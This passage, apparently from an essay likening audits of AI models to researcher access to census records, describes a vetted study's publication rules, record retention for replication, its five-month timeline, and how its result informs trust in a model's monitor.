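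The paper names the company and the model. Like a census paper, it carries an approval number and a disclaimer. Each redaction comes with a reason. The company must keep the eight versions for five years so that another sworn researcher can repeat the work. The study has taken about five months, and an economist would probably wait longer than that to see her first census record. By then the company may have replaced the model, but it may still use the same training method, and anyone deciding whether to rely on its monitor can use the result.
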